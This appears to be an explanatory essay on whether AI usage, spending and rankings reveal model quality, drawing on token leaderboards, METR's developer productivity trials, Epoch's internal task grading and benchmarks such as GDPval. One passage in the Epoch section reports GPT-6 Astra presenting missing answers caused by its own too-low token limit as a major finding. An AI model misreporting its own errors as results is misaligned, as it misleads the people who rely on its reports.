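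The best-known ranking was "Claudeonomics", which a Meta employee built and named after Anthropic's model. Munis (2026) reported that it covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The total was more than half of what all OpenRouter's customers used in a month that spring. It would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, though Meta probably paid much less.

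Some of this use was worthless. Meta employees could read each other's prompts, and The Pragmatic Engineer reports that the people at the top of the ranking were producing throwaway work. Meta dropped the ranking after criticism on social media. In May, Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon staff ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar list. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had since scrapped its list and that a senior executive had told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

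These stories show that token counts can rise a lot without any change in a model's capability. They are weaker evidence that people wanted status. Titles and rankings appeal to pride, and it wasn't clear that ranking high at Amazon brought much else. But employees may also have worried about their jobs or wanted to please a manager who had told them to use more AI. The reports are mostly anecdotes, and none compares use before and after a ranking appeared, or use under public and private rankings.

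Tokenmaxxing also differs from what Veblen described, because his consumers showed off by spending their own money. An engineer who uses $20,000 of tokens shows only that the employer is willing to pay. The rankings counted tokens, so they rewarded people for using more AI, regardless of which model was better. Someone trying to reach the top would benefit from picking a model that needs many steps to finish a job.

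### When someone else pays

Buyers ordinarily spend money they could have used for something else. But employers, AI companies and cloud vendors often cover part or all of the cost of a model, and the payment is then weaker evidence of what the user thinks of it.

Zou's survey shows how much it matters who pays:

| Assistant | Users who pay for it themselves | Users whose employer or school pays |
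|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 25% | 7% |
| Claude | 23% | 11% |
| Grok | 18% | 3% |
| Gemini | 12% | 6% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 8% | 20% |

Counting employers' payments moves Copilot from behind Gemini to ahead of it in share of paying users. An employer's purchase can be good evidence of a model's capability, because a company may test several models before it signs a contract. But the purchase reflects the judgment of the person who signed, who may have cared most about security or an existing contract. The staff may also hardly use the product.

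Employees who don't see the bill have no reason to choose a cheaper model when one would be good enough. A consultant at Bain told the Associated Press that staff at many companies used Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable and expensive models, for everything, including writing emails. At such companies, spending on Opus overstates how much of the work needed it.

A flat-rate plan has a similar effect, because once a subscriber has paid, each extra request costs them nothing until they reach the plan's limit. At $1.86 per million tokens, the average price of closed models on OpenRouter in mid-2025, 100 million tokens would cost $186. An API customer who pays that has shown that they expect the work to be worth at least $186. If a $20 plan allows the same use, its subscriber has shown only that they expect the work to be worth at least $20. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said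 in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it more than expected.

Bundles make it hard to tell what the customer is paying for. Google and Microsoft both sell AI assistants as part of their office software. Suppose a firm values the office software at $30 a month per employee and the assistant at $1, and the bundle costs $25. The firm buys the bundle and its staff count as paying AI users, although the firm would have paid almost nothing for the assistant alone.

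Vendor credits can even lead a customer to choose a weaker model. Cloud companies give young firms credits that may work only on the models the vendor offers. Suppose a startup can pay $2 a task for model A from the earlier example, which succeeds 80% of the time, or use credits on a model that succeeds 75% of the time. The credits have no other use, so the second model is free to the startup and is the better choice for any task worth less than $40. If the vendor lists that model at $10 a task, its sales figures may show $10 of demand for each task, although the startup gave up nothing.

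*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T had capped employees' AI use by June 2026. Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months. Employees with a limited budget have to decide which tasks are worth an expensive model, so their spending should now be better evidence of what they think the model can do than it was when their employers rewarded them for using more.

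## Trials that compare users' choices with measured results

An employee with a limited token budget will spend it where they think a model helps most, but they may be wrong about where that is. A few studies can check such beliefs because they measure the results of the work separately from users' opinions of the tool.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 open-source developers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code.

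The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. Before starting a task, the developer predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

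The developers defined each job before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so producing more code with AI could not by itself make them look more productive. With AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for every hour they had expected a job to take, but the jobs took longer.

| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in time per job |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, in advance | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | −38% |
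| The developers, in advance | −24% |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Allowing for the margin of error, tasks took between 2% and 39% longer with AI. At the central estimate, a job that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80.

Becker and colleagues looked for faults in the experiment that could explain the slowdown. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed by a similar amount. Some said they had used AI more than usual because of the experiment, but the others were slower too. With only 16 developers, these comparisons are rough. The slowdown may also be specific to familiar work. It was larger on tasks the developers knew well, and someone new to a project might have gained from the same tools.

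### Why the developers kept using AI

These developers had no token target from an employer and could always do a task without AI. Screen recordings show that they used it in about 84% of the tasks where they had the choice. Becker and colleagues also report high retention on Cursor. An analyst who saw only the usage records would have concluded that AI was making the developers more productive.

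Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and the recordings show that they were idle for more of the time when using it. A person may reasonably accept a job that takes 20 minutes longer if it is less tiring. Their use of the tool would then show that they value it, but not that it helps them work faster. Lower effort can't be the whole explanation, though, because the developers also said that AI had saved them time.

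Buyers can be willing to pay a lot for a tool that loses them money. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and at that rate a job that takes two hours without AI would cost an employer $57 more with it. The developers thought AI saved them 24 minutes on such a job, worth $60, so a $20 subscription would have seemed to pay for itself on the first job.

The developers could generally estimate time reasonably well, and their forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They were also critical of the AI's suggestions and accepted fewer than 44% of them. But they did each job only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken under the other condition. The time they spent on AI was also easy to overlook because it came in small pieces. Checking and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time, and waiting for it took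 4%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence of what AI can do for programmers now. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more likely to persist than the slowdown, because people still rarely do the same job twice to compare tools. However, a large effect is harder to misjudge than a small one. The developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (119 divided by 80). An error of that size can make a slight slowdown feel like a gain, but someone who finishes a week's work in a day has surely saved time.

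### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and again randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

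The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some jobs for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the jobs that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. Some developers also ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each job had taken.

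To see how holding back jobs affects the estimate, suppose a developer has 100 jobs that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60.

| Jobs submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 200 | 160 | 20% |
| All but 20 of those that AI speeds up | 160 | 140 | 12.5% |
| Only the 60 that AI doesn't speed up | 120 | 120 | 0% |

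As AI gets better at some tasks, developers have more reason to keep those tasks out of the trial, so a trial like this could show no improvement even while the tools were improving quickly. METR thinks the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the developers who stayed out are probably the ones who rely on AI most.

### What a refusal reveals

Developers' reluctance to work without AI, which spoiled METR's measurement, is a revealed preference because those who refused to take part turned down money. METR offered $50 an hour for work the developers chose themselves and banned AI for about half of it. If the two halves took equally long, the pay came to $100 for each hour without AI. A developer who refused therefore valued avoiding such an hour, along with the bother of taking part in a study, at more than $100.

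By the same arithmetic, the first trial had offered $300 for each hour without AI. Pay fell by two-thirds while the models improved, so the rise in refusals can't be attributed to better AI alone. From interviews and surveys, METR concluded that higher expectations of AI were the main reason and that the lower pay probably contributed. Randomly assigning developers different pay rates would separate the two effects. The share who refused at each rate would also show how much developers valued AI. The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a similar method, with offers to give up AI for a month, but these developers would actually have to work without it.

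A refusal costs the developer money, but it doesn't show that they are right. The developers in the first trial would presumably have paid for the 20% speed-up they thought they had. One participant in the second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This could describe a big difference in speed, but also a loss of comfort or a change of habit.

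A refusal to work without AI also doesn't show which model is best. Someone who won't give up AI may be equally happy with Anthropic's coding agent or OpenAI's. Researchers could find out by banning one company's models at a time and counting how many developers refuse. The jobs that developers hold back show where they think AI helps most. Researchers could check whether the developers are right by giving a sample of those jobs to other programmers, with and without AI.

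### Other estimates of the gain

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. If they overestimated their speed by the same factor as the developers in 2025, they would actually have been about twice as fast. The factor need not be the same for other people and newer tools, but a real gain would remain even if respondents had overestimated heavily.

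The same respondents thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial, which found a slowdown. The survey asked about value rather than speed, so both results could be true. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suggests its staff may have been thinking of earlier research on how people misjudge AI's benefits.

Records of finished work don't rely on people's impressions, but they have other problems. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers, though some colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. METR's first trial gives a reason to doubt that assumption, but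 even if the new code is 47% longer for the same work, Anthropic's staff would still be doing more than five times as much coding.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used AI models to estimate how long each person's contributions in a day would have taken an experienced developer without AI. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, the estimate was over 24 hours, which is more than anyone could work in a day. The estimates could be too high, but these records still make it likely that many of the developers who refused to work without AI in 2026 were right about its benefits.

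### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch has also graded AI models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers gave his tasks to the best agents of the time, which failed every one. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended this to a set of regular jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The October round had 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a rubric listing the requirements Epoch would expect an employee's work to meet, and a model's score is the share of those requirements it meets.

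In October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. On 17 November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra had also averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. These two newer models roughly tie at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

None of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, had advertised professional work that matches industry standards.

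A model that scores 65% may have met only the easy requirements, so the score doesn't show that it can do two-thirds of the job. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about those models' abilities. A manager who didn't check the setup could have published a false result. Fable 5.1, when asked for a chart in Epoch's style, produced one that was obviously overcrowded.

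The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. This may partly explain the gap in November, since most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade. A near tie on the index can also hide differences between fields. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the earlier OpenAI model leads Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the whole index but trails it 164 to 167 on software engineering.

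The 17-point gap may be partly luck. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The margin of error on the average difference would be about 17 points, as large as the gap. The grades also reflect what one research group wants from its staff, and another employer might care less about how a chart looks.

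In one case, a model's test results led directly to its use. Epoch dropped a simple charting task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. It could do so with confidence because its staff had graded the charts first, but few customers test a model so carefully.

### Whether users saw the same gap

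Users had little time to notice a difference between the November models. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*), eight days before Epoch's results. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in the middle of the month. No public figures seem to compare the two on votes, tokens or spending.

Arena's November rankings favour Fable 5.2, but they are weak evidence about how it compares with GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 ranked first for agents and seventh for text, and no OpenAI model was in the top 15 for text. If GPT-6.2 Astra was already included, it ranked below Fable 5.2 in both.

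Epoch's graders rated the October pair, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, level. Improvado, a marketing-software company that compared the two, reports that Arena's agent ranking put Fable 5.1 first, but with a lead within the margin of error. The two methods agree, but this is weak evidence because a measure too crude to separate any two models would also produce a tie. On OpenRouter, GPT-6 Astra ranked only 20th of 26 models by tokens used that month, despite its joint first place with Epoch's graders.

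Even several months of data might not show whether Fable 5.2 does better work. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in Artificial Analysis's tests the model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model. Many customers will save it for hard jobs. Mowshowitz (2026) recommends this in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and expects the model to be no better than the older Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Its total token count could still be high because it uses so many tokens per job.

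Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the two models in the opposite order in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from fields where they think the best models are most valuable, including chip design, biology, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it was poor at software engineering, and they called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. A research group that bought Fable and a chip designer that bought Astra could both be choosing the better model for their work. Their combined purchases would then show no clear winner, even if both buyers had noticed a difference between the models.

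### Professionals as judges

In 2025, OpenAI tested models on tasks from 44 occupations in a benchmark called GDPval. Professionals in each field compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which, so the model's name couldn't sway them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human expert in just under half of the comparisons. The result is easier to trust because OpenAI was reporting that a competitor's model came first.

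OpenAI reported that Claude stood out for layout and formatting, and that OpenAI's own GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Presentation therefore seems to influence professionals as well as Arena's voters, so even experts' preferences in blind comparisons don't measure correctness alone.

Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that such self-contained tasks leave out much of a job, including meetings and building a client's trust. A high score on them may overstate how useful a model would be to an employer.

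The Remote Labor Index is a harder test that uses complete freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Evaluators compare a model's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. The Decoder reports that the 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The best model succeeded on 2.5% of them when the index began. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on about 16%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

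Fable 5 was therefore about twice as likely as Opus 4.8 to do a project to a professional standard, yet Ramp's economist called businesses' adoption of it mediocre. These findings are compatible, partly because Ramp counts companies that pay Anthropic, so a customer that moved from Opus to Fable would not change the count. Fable 5 also failed on five projects in six, and a company that needs someone to check and redo most of the work may see little reason to pay more. A large gain in capability can have almost no effect on sales until the model is reliable enough to use.

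### What users can and can't judge

To know whether they have chosen the right model, users need to know whether its work is correct and how well another model would have done. They often know only one of these.

| What the user judges | What they can check | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| How long a job will take | The time it took in the end | METR's developers were fairly good at this |
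| Whether AI saved time | Nothing, unless someone repeats the job without AI | The developers thought they were faster when they were slower |
| Whether a chart is clear | The chart itself | Epoch's staff could tell when it was good enough to use |
| Whether an experiment supports its conclusion | The setup, if they know what to look for | GPT-6 Astra presented its own error as a finding |
| Whether personal advice is sound | Very little at the time | People gave flattering advice higher ratings |

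A programmer who runs a model's code soon learns whether it works, but not whether another model would have written it faster. An Arena voter sees two answers side by side, but often can't tell whether either is correct. People should judge models best when they can both compare them and check the results, for instance when a company runs two models on the same sample of its work.

Arena's agent rankings come close to this kind of trial because they compare randomly assigned models on real jobs, but users may approve work that is wrong. Experts could grade a random sample of the approved jobs to measure how often this happens and whether it happens more with some models than others.
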